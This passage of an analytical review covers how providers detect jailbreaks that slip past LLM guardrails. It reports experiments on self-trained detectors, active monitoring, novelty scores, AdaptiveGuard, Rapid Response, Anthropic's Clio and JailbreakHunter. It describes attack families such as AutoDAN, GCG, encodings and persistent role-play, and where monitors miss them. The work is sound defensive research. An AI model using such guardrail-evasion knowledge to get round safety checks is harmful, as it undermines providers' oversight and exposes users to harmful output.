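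Self-training has also failed on malware. Chen and colleagues mention DroidEvolver, an earlier detector that updated itself with its own labels and, later researchers found, quickly poisoned itself. The jailbreak detector may have done so much better because jailbreaks drifted more slowly. A detector that misses a few attacks in a hundred produces far cleaner labels than one that misses a third. But the speed of drift varies widely within security. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F-score of an established malware classifier fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 between the first and last quarters of a test running from June 2023 to December 2024. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically, and found that misses rose sharply as the gap between training and testing grew. Jailbreaks may not always change as slowly as they appeared to in 2023.

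### Testing what an exploit does

The separate tool that Piet and colleagues built for out-of-distribution attacks is active monitoring, which tests whether a suspected exploit also works with other payloads. The logic has three steps:

1. Keep only conversations in which a moderation tool flags the chatbot's answer as harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the suspected exploit from its payload.
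3. Combine the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each of a different type, and count how many types of harmful answer a test model gives.

The system reports a jailbreak if the ten answers show at least five types of harm. An ordinary harmful request that the chatbot happened to answer usually fails this test, because the test model refuses the other requests. A jailbreak written for one purpose also fails, because the model keeps answering the original request, so all ten answers show the same type of harm.

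With a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, but only 81.5% of all attempts. The first figure makes the monitoring look better than it is, because the moderation tool that carries out the first step also classifies answers as harmful or not. An attack that produced a harmful answer the tool didn't flag wouldn't count as a miss.

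Another test used two families of automatically generated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, that aren't in the dataset. The percentages below are the attacks' success rates.

| Attack family | Active monitoring | Self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

A detector that caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the ten-month data therefore missed at least 86% of successful attacks from each of the two unfamiliar families. It missed them even though the team had paired the exploits with ordinary, recognisable harmful requests. The 2,800 prompts came from only 56 exploits, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The paper also doesn't give the detector's scores for the attacks it missed. The scores may have been far below the threshold, or just short of it, where boundary sampling would have found many of the attacks.

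Active monitoring missed many of these attacks because the second step often failed when part of the prompt was gibberish. It also misses answers that look harmless on their own, a weakness it shares with Anthropic's original output classifier. But unlike clustering, it can catch an exploit from a single conversation.

On the ten-month data, running active monitoring on everything the self-trained detector allowed raised the true positive rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Together, the two tools caught 99.97% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. Piet and colleagues report that 57% of the attacks that the self-trained detector missed produced harmful answers, and that active monitoring could detect 75% of those. These percentages would fit seven missed attacks, of which four produced harmful answers and three of those four were detectable. The results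 on AutoDAN and GCG are much stronger evidence that the two tools complement each other.

The team suggests using active monitoring to alert analysts to possible threats, since its false positives make it risky for automatic retraining. Analysts would still need to decide what to read first. In a million approved conversations, a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless ones, ten times the label budget in the earlier invented example. The separation step could help analysts choose, because it produces exploits without their payloads. Clustering those exploits might avoid much of the problem of embeddings sorting by topic.

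### What the ten months leave out

The dataset covers single-turn, universal jailbreaks written by people, and the study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who keeps trying until something works could change an exploit far faster than we would expect from votes on a website.

Attacks are also much too common in the dataset to reflect realistic traffic, as about one prompt in six is a jailbreak. This matters a lot for self-training, in which the detector retrains on its own labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label about 20 of the dataset's harmless prompts as attacks, while correctly labeling almost 3,900 attacks. In traffic with one attack in 10,000, the same rate would produce about ten wrong attack labels for every correct one. Unless people checked those labels first, a detector that retrained on them would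 learn mainly from false alarms.

The sources of the prompts could also make detection easier. Nearly all the jailbreaks come from websites and forums, while the harmless prompts come from people chatting with a bot. A detector might partly learn to tell the sources apart, which would make its own labels more reliable than they would be on real traffic. The team found 54 jailbreaks in WildChat, but they checked only prompts that had drawn a toxic answer, so a few more probably remain among the harmless examples.

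Comparing detectors at a fixed false positive rate also doesn't show whether a provider could maintain that rate in use. The provider has to choose the threshold in advance, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one set of harmless prompts may produce a different false positive rate once ordinary traffic changes.

### Following newer attacks over time

In a more recent example, Ming and colleagues updated Sangfor's guardrail six times between April and June 2026, each time after a new threat had got past the version in use. The table gives the guardrail's F-score on each threat just before and after the update that added examples of that threat.

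| Threat, in order of appearance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updating the guardrail on earlier threats did little to improve its scores on later ones. Five updates raised the score on requests disguised in mathematical symbols from 58.0 to 68.7, and the update that included examples of them raised it to 97.0. The researchers chose threats that had already got through, so low starting scores were expected. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how often attacks change this abruptly, but it does show that a guardrail in use can face sudden changes as well as the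 slow drift in the 2023 data.

An update took 16 to 24 hours once the company had examples, but finding the examples was still largely manual. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new jailbreak techniques unreliable, so staff collect them from customer reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. To find new kinds of harmful content, the system uses embeddings to pick out conversations that are unusually far from their ten nearest training examples, then clusters them and sends clusters of at least 30 to reviewers. Ming and colleagues note that customers uncover most of these new kinds of content, but don't report how many were found through clustering.

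*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a method for detecting change without labels. It compares a guardrail's most recent scores with an earlier sample and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. With a window of 100 scores, it detected 86.8% of artificial changes, after about 40 prompts on average. But most of those changes replaced harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones. If one approved conversation in 10,000 is an attack, 99% of windows contain no attacks, so the alarm would mostly respond to changes in what ordinary users do.

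*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed specifically to detect new attack methods. The system compares the chatbot's internal activations for the last ten attack prompts with those for each known method. It raises an alarm if no known method explains them at three consecutive steps. It detected about 46% of unfamiliar methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 65%. The test used simulated switches between methods and a stream containing only attacks. To use the system on approved traffic, a team would first have to separate the missed attacks from everything else.

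## Experiments with attack types left out of training

Nobody can test a guardrail on attacks that don't exist yet, so researchers leave a known kind of attack out of the training data and check whether the guardrail still handles it. These experiments give researchers much more control over what the guardrail learns from than the ten-month study did, but they don't follow attacks over time.

### How far accuracy falls

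*When Benchmarks Lie* compares two ways of testing attack detectors, using about 105,000 prompts (47% malicious) from 18 public datasets. The detectors are linear probes on the activations of four open models, similar to the first stage of Anthropic's production system. The usual test holds back a random fifth of the prompts, so the probe trains on other prompts from the same datasets. The stricter test holds back a whole dataset, trains a probe on the rest, and repeats this for each dataset.

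For the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so the share of such pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from one in 250 to about one in 11. Across the four models, AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy on familiar and withheld sources:

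| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated contexts and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
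| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The usual test poorly predicted how a probe would do on any particular withheld dataset. On one dataset of instructions planted in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks and a probe on a small Qwen model caught none. Detection was also much worse at the strict thresholds that providers prefer. At a threshold where the Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, it caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks from withheld datasets.

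Many of these missed attacks seem to have scored far below the threshold of 0.5, because the threshold with the best overall F-score was 0.01. If they had scored just under 0.5, lowering the threshold slightly would have caught them, and lowering it further would only have added false positives. One large dataset lowers the overall figure because it is 95% malicious, so flagging everything works well there, but 0.01 was also best for Deepset, which is only 37% malicious. Reviewers who sampled prompts scoring near 0.5 would have missed attacks with such low scores.

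In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten ready-made guardrails on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, but only from 56.2% to 49.7% for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young suspects that some guardrails had been trained on the public prompts, but can't prove it.

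His comparison exaggerates the drop for lenient guardrails, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless and only ten of the new ones are. Llama Guard 3 8B, which allowed nearly everything, scored 51.1% on the public prompts and 24.8% on the new ones. But the published rates suggest that it caught only slightly fewer of the new attacks (about 19%) than of the public ones (about 22%). The same calculation for Qwen3Guard still gives a fall from about 91% to 30%. However, some of the new prompts resemble ordinary workplace questions, so a guardrail wasn't obviously wrong to allow them.

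In a smaller but cleaner comparison, *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, then on the same requests rewritten with three jailbreak techniques. Llama Guard blocked 72% of the originals, 50% of those wrapped in a template, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those that were encoded. The underlying requests were the same each time, so the jailbreak techniques must account for the difference.

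The obvious remedy is to train on more varied data. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an early detector that had high F-scores on familiar data but scored 0.46 on a withheld dataset. Its developers then added datasets covering more languages and techniques. This should help with those techniques, but once a dataset is used for training, it can no longer be used to test the detector on unfamiliar attacks.

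### Scoring how unusual an input is

A novelty detector measures how far an input is from everything the guardrail has trained on. One simple score is the distance to the kth-nearest training example:

d_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z is the embedding of input x, and z₍ₖ₎ is the embedding of its kth-nearest training example. Using only the nearest example (k = 1) is risky because a single stray text in the training data could make a new attack look familiar. If the nearest example is at distance 0.1 and the tenth-nearest at 0.9, setting k to 10 shows that the input is isolated.

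Mahalanobis distance compares an input with the average of the training data and takes into account how the features normally vary together. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) gives the standard formula:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

f(x) is the list of features for input x, μ is the average over known prompts, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Engineers estimate μ and Σ from known prompts, compute the distance for each new one, and flag those above a threshold.

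Suppose a prompt has two features, the amount of program code and the amount of punctuation. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because code contains a lot of punctuation.

| Prompt | Code | Punctuation | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much code, much punctuation | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Much code, little punctuation | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

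Both prompts are the same ordinary distance from the average, but the second has a much rarer combination of features. If the features follow a normal distribution, only 1% of known prompts have a Mahalanobis distance above about 3.03. A threshold set there would flag the second prompt and allow the first.

Unlike clustering, either score can flag an attack that someone uses only once, but both also flag unusual harmless requests. If a detector flagged the 10,000 most unusual of a million approved conversations and reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged ones at random, they would have a 10% chance of reading any particular flagged attack.

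Clustering lets reviewers dismiss 200 similar harmless requests after reading a few, whereas a novelty detector flags each one separately. It would make sense to cluster the flagged requests, as Sangfor does, and to read some of those that fit no cluster individually, so that one-off attacks aren't missed after being flagged.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to use known attacks as well as harmless prompts. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) scores an input by its distance to its 50th-nearest harmless example minus its distance to its 50th-nearest malicious one. An odd harmless request 0.9 from harmless examples and 1.3 from attacks scores −0.4, which counts as harmless even if 0.9 is unusually far. But this turns the novelty detector back into a classifier with a decision boundary. A new attack 1.2 from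 both kinds of example scores zero, and one slightly closer to harmless text counts as harmless.

Distance-based detection works poorly when an attack is a small part of otherwise ordinary text. *When Benchmarks Lie* includes a detector that compares an input's Mahalanobis distances to the average attack and the average harmless prompt. On a withheld dataset of emails with injected instructions, it caught 34.0% of attacks, while the ordinary linear probe caught 71.4%. However, it wrongly flagged fewer of the Enron emails than the probe did.

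Attackers can also try to make their inputs look normal to a detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on deliberately altered images. The detection rate fell from 100% to zero once the attacker took distance into account, even without knowing the detector's exact settings. This may be more difficult with prompts, because text is harder to adjust in small steps than an image. Still, a high detection rate against attackers who ignore the detector is weak evidence that it would catch those who try to evade it.

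### AdaptiveGuard

Yang and colleagues wanted a guardrail that could find new attacks and learn from them without anyone reviewing traffic. They developed AdaptiveGuard with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer service chatbot. AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2, a language model small enough to retrain with little compute.

They trained it to separate 12,233 unsafe prompts from 6,905 safe ones, all under 100 characters long. At the same time, they used 17,176 public jailbreaks to teach it to give unfamiliar inputs different confidence scores from ordinary ones. In use, AdaptiveGuard handles each prompt as follows:

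1. Classify the prompt as safe or unsafe.
2. Measure its Mahalanobis distance to the average safe training prompt and to the average unsafe one, and keep the smaller distance.
3. If this exceeds a threshold, treat the prompt as out-of-distribution and use it to update the guardrail.

The updates use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

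To test the novelty detector, Yang and colleagues applied each of ten jailbreak techniques to 105 harmful requests and mixed the results with 954 ordinary prompts. The best threshold was the 99th percentile of distances in the training data. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. A 99th-percentile threshold should flag only about 1%, but distances are often smaller for a model's training examples than for new prompts, even when both come from the same source.

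The precision of 96.8% would be far lower on real traffic because more than half the test prompts were jailbreaks. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with the same error rates would catch 96 of the 100 attacks in a million conversations and raise about 35,000 false alarms. Only about one in 360 flagged conversations would be an attack.

Even the 3.5% figure may be too optimistic. The ordinary prompts came from the same collection as the training data, and two thirds were plainly worded harmful requests, so only 314 were harmless. None of the tests used unusual harmless requests, such as long documents, encoded text or questions in rare languages. AdaptiveGuard had learned what was normal from prompts of under 100 characters, and many jailbreaks are far longer, so it might have detected them largely by length.

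The ten techniques were also probably not all new to the detector. Some are among the best-known jailbreaks on the internet, and Yang and colleagues don't report removing them from the 17,176 jailbreaks used in training. The test shows that distance can separate these jailbreaks from short, ordinary prompts, but it is weak evidence that distance can identify an unfamiliar exploit among everything people send to a chatbot.

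Yang and colleagues tested the automatic updates under even easier conditions. They updated the guardrail only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, which kept false alarms out of the training data. On real traffic, false alarms would far outnumber attacks, as they would in self-training, so people would still have to check the labels before the guardrail was trained on them.

Updating a guardrail can also make it forget what it learned earlier. AdaptiveGuard's F-score on the 954 ordinary prompts stayed at about 85% after updates with LoRA, but fell to 80% when the researchers retrained all of its parameters instead. The researchers restored the original guardrail before each new technique, so the experiment didn't test whether learning one attack made the guardrail forget another.

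They then updated a single copy of the guardrail on all ten techniques in sequence, and it blocked every test prompt for each one. When they stopped each round of updates once the guardrail had blocked 95% of the current attacks, it blocked 98% of test prompts on average. But they describe testing each technique after its own updates, not retesting the early ones at the end, so these results don't establish their claim that the guardrail retained its defences against earlier attacks, though it may be true.

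### What one discovery is worth

*Rapid Response*, from 2024, is still the most detailed experiment on how much protection one example of a new attack provides once reviewers have found it. It assumes that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak after the chatbot has answered.

They used six jailbreaking strategies against three chatbots protected by Llama Guard 2. For each strategy, they took one or more successful examples and had a language model write 1,000 imitations with different harmful requests. They then compared five ways of using this material:

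- retraining the guardrail
- training a simple classifier on embeddings
- writing text patterns that match the attacks
- showing the guardrail the most similar known attacks along with each new prompt
- adding a warning to each prompt before the chatbot receives it

Retraining worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of attacks using modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Text patterns also worked well on the original strategies, but their performance fell much more than retraining's on the modified versions.

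Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the guardrail on repeated copies of the one real example, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. Reviewers who have found one example of an exploit may therefore gain more by searching for a different exploit than by reading the rest of the cluster, because a language model can supply many of the missing examples.

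The imitations were less reliable for some kinds of attack. The researchers found many that didn't faithfully reproduce the original, including an attempt at an encoded attack that no longer made the intended request when decoded. Yang and colleagues' later results suggest that such attacks are also harder to learn from real examples. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates, each on a single jailbreak, to reach its best detection rate for a technique. Two updates were enough for some fixed templates, but encoding and translation into Zulu took longer, and the slowest technique needed 38. For these slower techniques, the other conversations in a cluster could be very useful.

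Yang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests written in the same encoding as the attacks, so a guardrail could pass their test by blocking everything in that encoding, without recognising harm. *Rapid Response* did measure wrongful refusals on WildChat and found only a small increase after retraining. But the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably helped.

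The modified strategies in *Rapid Response* were all variants of attacks the guardrail had already trained on, although the paper calls them out-of-distribution. For example, one used a different code, and another added more turns of the kind that made the original work. In a harder test, on Sangfor's guardrail, updates for five threats did little to help with a sixth. Discovering an attack therefore seems to help a lot against the same exploit and its close variants, but much less against an unrelated one.

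### Are withheld families a fair test?

A withheld dataset differs from the training data in more than its attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier could identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a detector could learn to recognise sources instead of attacks. The Enron emails contain no attacks, yet the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them when it hadn't trained on that dataset. Some of the drop on withheld data must come from unfamiliar writing and formatting.

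This could make the tests harsher than real use, where attacks and harmless requests arrive through the same chatbot. The effect of style is hard to remove. Seven standard techniques for making detectors less dependent on their sources changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, because the features that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify attacks.

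Related datasets create the opposite problem, because an attack family can be left out of training while similar data stays in. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of such requests on average when only one of the two was missing from training, and 44.6% when both were. Withholding both of the main jailbreak datasets lowered detection only from 70.8% to 69.8%, but other datasets that mix jailbreaks with harmless prompts apparently stayed in training.

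Exact copies were less of a problem, since none of the malicious prompts appeared in more than one dataset. Shared requests are harder to avoid. *Rapid Response* used different requests for training and testing but took them all from AdvBench, so they probably had similar subjects and phrasing. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a sensible precaution: the attacks used to tune a detector should share neither prompts nor templates with those used to test it. Even then, the detector's underlying language model may have been originally trained on text about a famous jailbreak.

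The most important difference is that public jailbreaks became known because they worked on some chatbot, whereas the missed attacks in approved traffic have already got past the guardrail in question. An attacker who keeps changing a prompt until it passes will produce attacks that are harder for that guardrail to catch than those in a random public family. Results also depend heavily on which family researchers withhold, as active monitoring's uneven results on AutoDAN and GCG showed. Withheld families are useful for comparing detectors, but a provider can't use them to determine what share of unknown attacks it will catch.

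These experiments could also overstate how well embedding clustering works. Prompts from the same dataset had more similar embeddings than prompts from different ones, so a withheld attack family mixed into harmless conversations might form a cluster just because it came from a different dataset. A fairer experiment would combine several exploits with the same set of harmful requests, include harmless requests written in each exploit's style, and withhold one exploit at a time. Both the attacks and the harmless requests would then look unfamiliar, so a method would have to do more than detect unfamiliar inputs.

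## What records of real use have shown

Every attack found in real traffic is one that somebody sent to a working chatbot, so real traffic avoids the main problem with withheld attack families. But nobody knows in advance which messages are attacks, so a provider can count the attacks its staff have found but can't tell what share of the total they make up. The fullest account of a search through real traffic comes from Anthropic, whose staff both built and evaluated the system.

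### How Clio works and what it costs

Tamkin and colleagues published their description of Clio in December 2024. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarises the user's request in each conversation in at most two sentences. Clio then embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside it, then gives the cluster a name meant to capture what sets it apart. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from a few dozen broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones.

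Coordinated activity can evidently stay hidden if it is too small to form its own cluster. Anthropic therefore won't disclose how many clusters it uses for a given amount of traffic, because attackers could use that number to work out how small to keep their campaigns.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for summarising, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation and the prices of the time. The million conversations in the earlier invented example would cost about $490. Reviewers are scarcer than money, since labelling 1,000 conversations would take 33 hours if each took two minutes.

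To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without seeing the topics, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. On a further 19,488 chats about 18 harmful topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful material, which probably affected both how the chats were written and how they were sorted.

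Clio's 94% result is good evidence that it can describe what most people use a chatbot for, but much weaker evidence that it can find new attacks. Each of the 20 topics in the data made up about a twentieth of it, whereas a new exploit could be thousands of times rarer, and its users could be spread across all 20 topics.

Staff also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations, half random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, which works for a safety team as long as the model recognises them as harmful.

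### Where Clio and the classifiers disagreed

Tamkin and colleagues then used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag conversations for blocking or other action. They took a random sample of 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each one a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). For each cluster, they compared the average concern score with the share of its conversations the classifiers had flagged.

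The correlation between concern and flagging across clusters was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The team looked for mistakes in the clusters where the two diverged, because high concern with few flags suggests false negatives, and many flags with little concern suggests false positives.

| Conversations | What the classifiers did | Suspected error |
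|---|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit content | Often failed to flag them | False negatives |
| Requests for an uncensored novel with extreme content | Flagged 60% | False negatives |
| Unconstrained role play on sensitive themes | Flagged 31% | False negatives |
| Advice on CVs and job applications | Often flagged them | False positives |
| Programming questions related to security | Flagged several clusters | False positives |
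| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons | Often flagged them | False positives |

Some conversations in those clusters may have been within the rules, so the 60% and 31% aren't detection rates. A miss also didn't necessarily lead to a harmful answer, because Claude may have refused.

The translations are probably the most useful find, because they have an obvious pattern and engineers could respond by adding translated examples to the training data. The CVs have a pattern too. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the classifiers reacted to the personal details in them, which also appear in conversations about tracking people.

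It is unclear whether boundary sampling would have found the same mistakes, because the paper doesn't give the classifiers' scores for individual conversations. When a classifier flags 31% of a cluster, many of the other conversations may score just below the threshold, so reviewers sampling near the threshold would probably have found some of the role play. They might have taken longer to notice that the cases belonged together. The classifiers could have scored the translations far below the threshold, in which case boundary sampling would have found few or none of them.

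The biggest weakness in the comparison is that Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as the truth, although it is also a model's judgement. They checked it against human ratings of the same 200 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.84. But Anthropic's tools had already flagged half of those conversations, and telling flagged conversations from ordinary ones is much easier than recognising harm that the classifiers missed. If an exploit makes a harmful request look innocent to both the classifiers and Claude, its cluster gets few flags and a low concern score, so the two measures appear to agree even though both missed the harm.

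To keep their chart readable, Tamkin and colleagues also left out clusters with an average concern score below 1.75. If harmless conversations score 1 and attacks score 5, attacks would have to make up almost 19% of a cluster for it to appear on the chart.

The published misses are kinds of content or task that the classifiers handled badly, and none is a new jailbreak technique. The public evidence that Clio finds weaknesses in classifiers is therefore mostly about payloads, though Anthropic may have found new exploits and had good reasons not to publish them.

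### Accounts that looked harmless one at a time

Clio also found abuse that a classifier reading one conversation at a time would have had little chance of catching. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. An investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so "harmless" was the right label for each one, and reviewing conversations near the classifier's decision boundary would not have revealed a mistake.

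In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role play. This is the closest thing in the paper to a shared exploit. It does not prove that embeddings can group attacks by technique, because the conversations also had the same subject, which could have been enough to group them. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude.

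Some of these campaigns used formats that would have got past simple text matching, so grouping by meaning did help. But all the campaigns involved a lot of traffic, so they don't show that Clio would detect someone who used a private exploit 20 times.

Anthropic has also run Clio when it expected trouble but didn't know what kind. It did this in October 2024, after launching a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in the months before that year's US elections. For the elections, a model first picked out conversations related to American politics, and Clio clustered only those. This makes rare behaviour easier to find. If 10,000 of a million conversations are about politics and 20 of those are suspicious, the 20 make up 0.2% of the political conversations but only 0.002% of the full million.

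Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. Screening by subject worked because the team knew which subject to look for. A screening question would be harder to write for an unknown exploit, which can carry requests about anything.

### Starting from the harmful answers

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakHunter*, started from harmful answers and worked back to the prompts that had produced them. They wanted to find jailbreaks that users keep private, and they built a visual tool for searching two public collections: WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations. A search goes like this:

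1. The researcher sets a filter, such as English conversations with GPT-4 in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged something.
2. The tool embeds the user's side of each remaining conversation and draws a map with similar conversations close together.
3. It adds 666 known jailbreaks to the map and colours each region by the share of conversations with a flagged answer.
4. The researcher opens a suspicious conversation and compares each message with the five most similar known jailbreaks.

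A region with many flagged answers and no known jailbreaks nearby is a good place to look for something new.

In the first case study, a researcher who specialises in AI safety applied the filter described in step 1 and got 399 conversations. One region of the map contained 28 of them, 25 with flagged answers. Many of the 28 opened with almost the same words. In the conversation the researcher examined, the model's answers became harmful at the sixth turn. The prompt shared no long passage with any of the 666 known jailbreaks and seemed to use a different strategy from the most similar ones. It was new to the tool's collection, but an internet search showed that an earlier paper had already described it.

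Another researcher looked for attacks that had taken several attempts. He filtered WildChat for conversations in which the first answer looked like a refusal and a later one was harmful, which left 503. In one cluster, a user had repeated a role-play prompt after the model refused it, and the second attempt worked. In another conversation, the user reminded the model of its role whenever it began to refuse. The prompt seemed to be a variant of known jailbreaks, so the discovery was that users could overcome the model's refusals by persisting. Piet and colleagues couldn't have found this in their ten-month dataset, because it contains only single prompts.

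The filter probably helped more in finding jailbreaks than the map did. The first filter reduced a million conversations to 399, partly by excluding other models and languages, and one person could read that many in a few days. Nobody tested whether people found jailbreaks faster with the map than by reading those conversations in random order.

Nine experts tried the tool, and all found jailbreaks. Eight agreed that it made jailbreaks easy to identify, although the average rating for this was only 5.1 out of 7. The experts rated the map 6.3 for helping them spot suspicious conversations. Some thought the tool had too many functions for a beginner. At least two of the nine had also advised on its design, so they weren't entirely independent.

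Starting from flagged answers has much the same weakness as active monitoring, since an attack goes unnoticed if the moderation tool misses the harmful answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't capture all the subtler jailbreaks. The tool also overcounts attacks, because it counts any conversation with a flagged answer as a successful attack, even if the user simply asked for something and the model complied.

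Public logs also contain more attacks than a provider should expect in its own traffic. Jin and colleagues note that people attempt jailbreaks more often on anonymous public platforms. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, they found more attempts to test a model's limits than in Claude's traffic, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Public logs are useful for practising jailbreak detection, but jailbreaks are easier to find there than on a commercial service.

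### What people post on forums

The 666 known jailbreaks on the map apparently came from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of jailbreaks from places such as Reddit and Discord. According to Jin and colleagues, the study used simple rules to pick out the jailbreaks and community detection to identify the main types. Community detection treats each prompt as a point in a network, links related prompts, and looks for groups with many links inside them and few to other prompts.

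Forum posts are easier to group than approved traffic because most posts in a thread about jailbreaks are at least meant to be jailbreaks, whereas attacks in approved traffic are hidden among thousands of ordinary requests. Many posts also have a blank where the payload would go, which makes the embedding less likely to group them by topic. Forum posts are far from perfectly sorted, though, as Piet and colleagues found when they relabelled a collection of them.

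From forums, a provider can also learn about exploits that don't appear in its logs, including ones that nobody has tried on its chatbot yet and ones that people are using against a competitor. People who post them may explain how an exploit works or what they changed when an older version stopped working. The provider still needs its logs to find out whether anyone has used the exploit on its chatbot and whether it succeeded.

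Forum posts can help a team find attacks in its own traffic. Coleman and colleagues' search for rare images needed a first example, and a forum post can supply one for this kind of search. A team could embed a newly posted exploit and look for similar conversations in its approved traffic, including some from before the post appeared. This would find attacks that the guardrail confidently approved, without relying on its scores.

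But forums are becoming less useful. Jin and colleagues report that people increasingly discuss jailbreaks covertly, and an attacker who wants an exploit to keep working has good reason not to post it. Watching forums therefore helps most with popular exploits and their variants.

### Which tool gets the credit?

Providers also publish reports about the accounts they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes four cases:

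- a commercial influence operation that ran more than 100 social media bots and used Claude to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post
- an attempt to develop tools for breaking into security cameras with leaked passwords
- a recruitment scam whose operators had Claude improve the English in their messages to job seekers
- a novice who used Claude to develop malware beyond his or her own ability

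Anthropic says its investigators used Clio and hierarchical summarisation, and that these techniques, together with classifiers, allowed it to detect, investigate and ban the accounts. Hierarchical summarisation condenses individual interactions into summaries and then summarises those summaries. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues presented hierarchical summarisation in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* as a way to monitor Claude's use of computers, and described it as early research.

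This joint credit makes the cases hard to use as evidence for either method. Clio may have detected all four first, or it may only have helped investigators understand accounts that a classifier had already flagged. Anthropic describes its investigations as a safety net for harms that its standard detection doesn't catch, so classifiers probably missed at least some of this activity. They could miss it because the harm becomes apparent only from the account's wider activity. A request to improve the English in a message to a job applicant looks innocent, and Anthropic says that some of the camera techniques also have legitimate uses.

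The report doesn't describe any of the four cases as a jailbreak. Like the accounts asking for search-engine keywords, these cases suggest that summaries help when the evidence is spread over many conversations, but they don't show how well summaries reveal a new exploit. Anthropic chose the cases to illustrate trends, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

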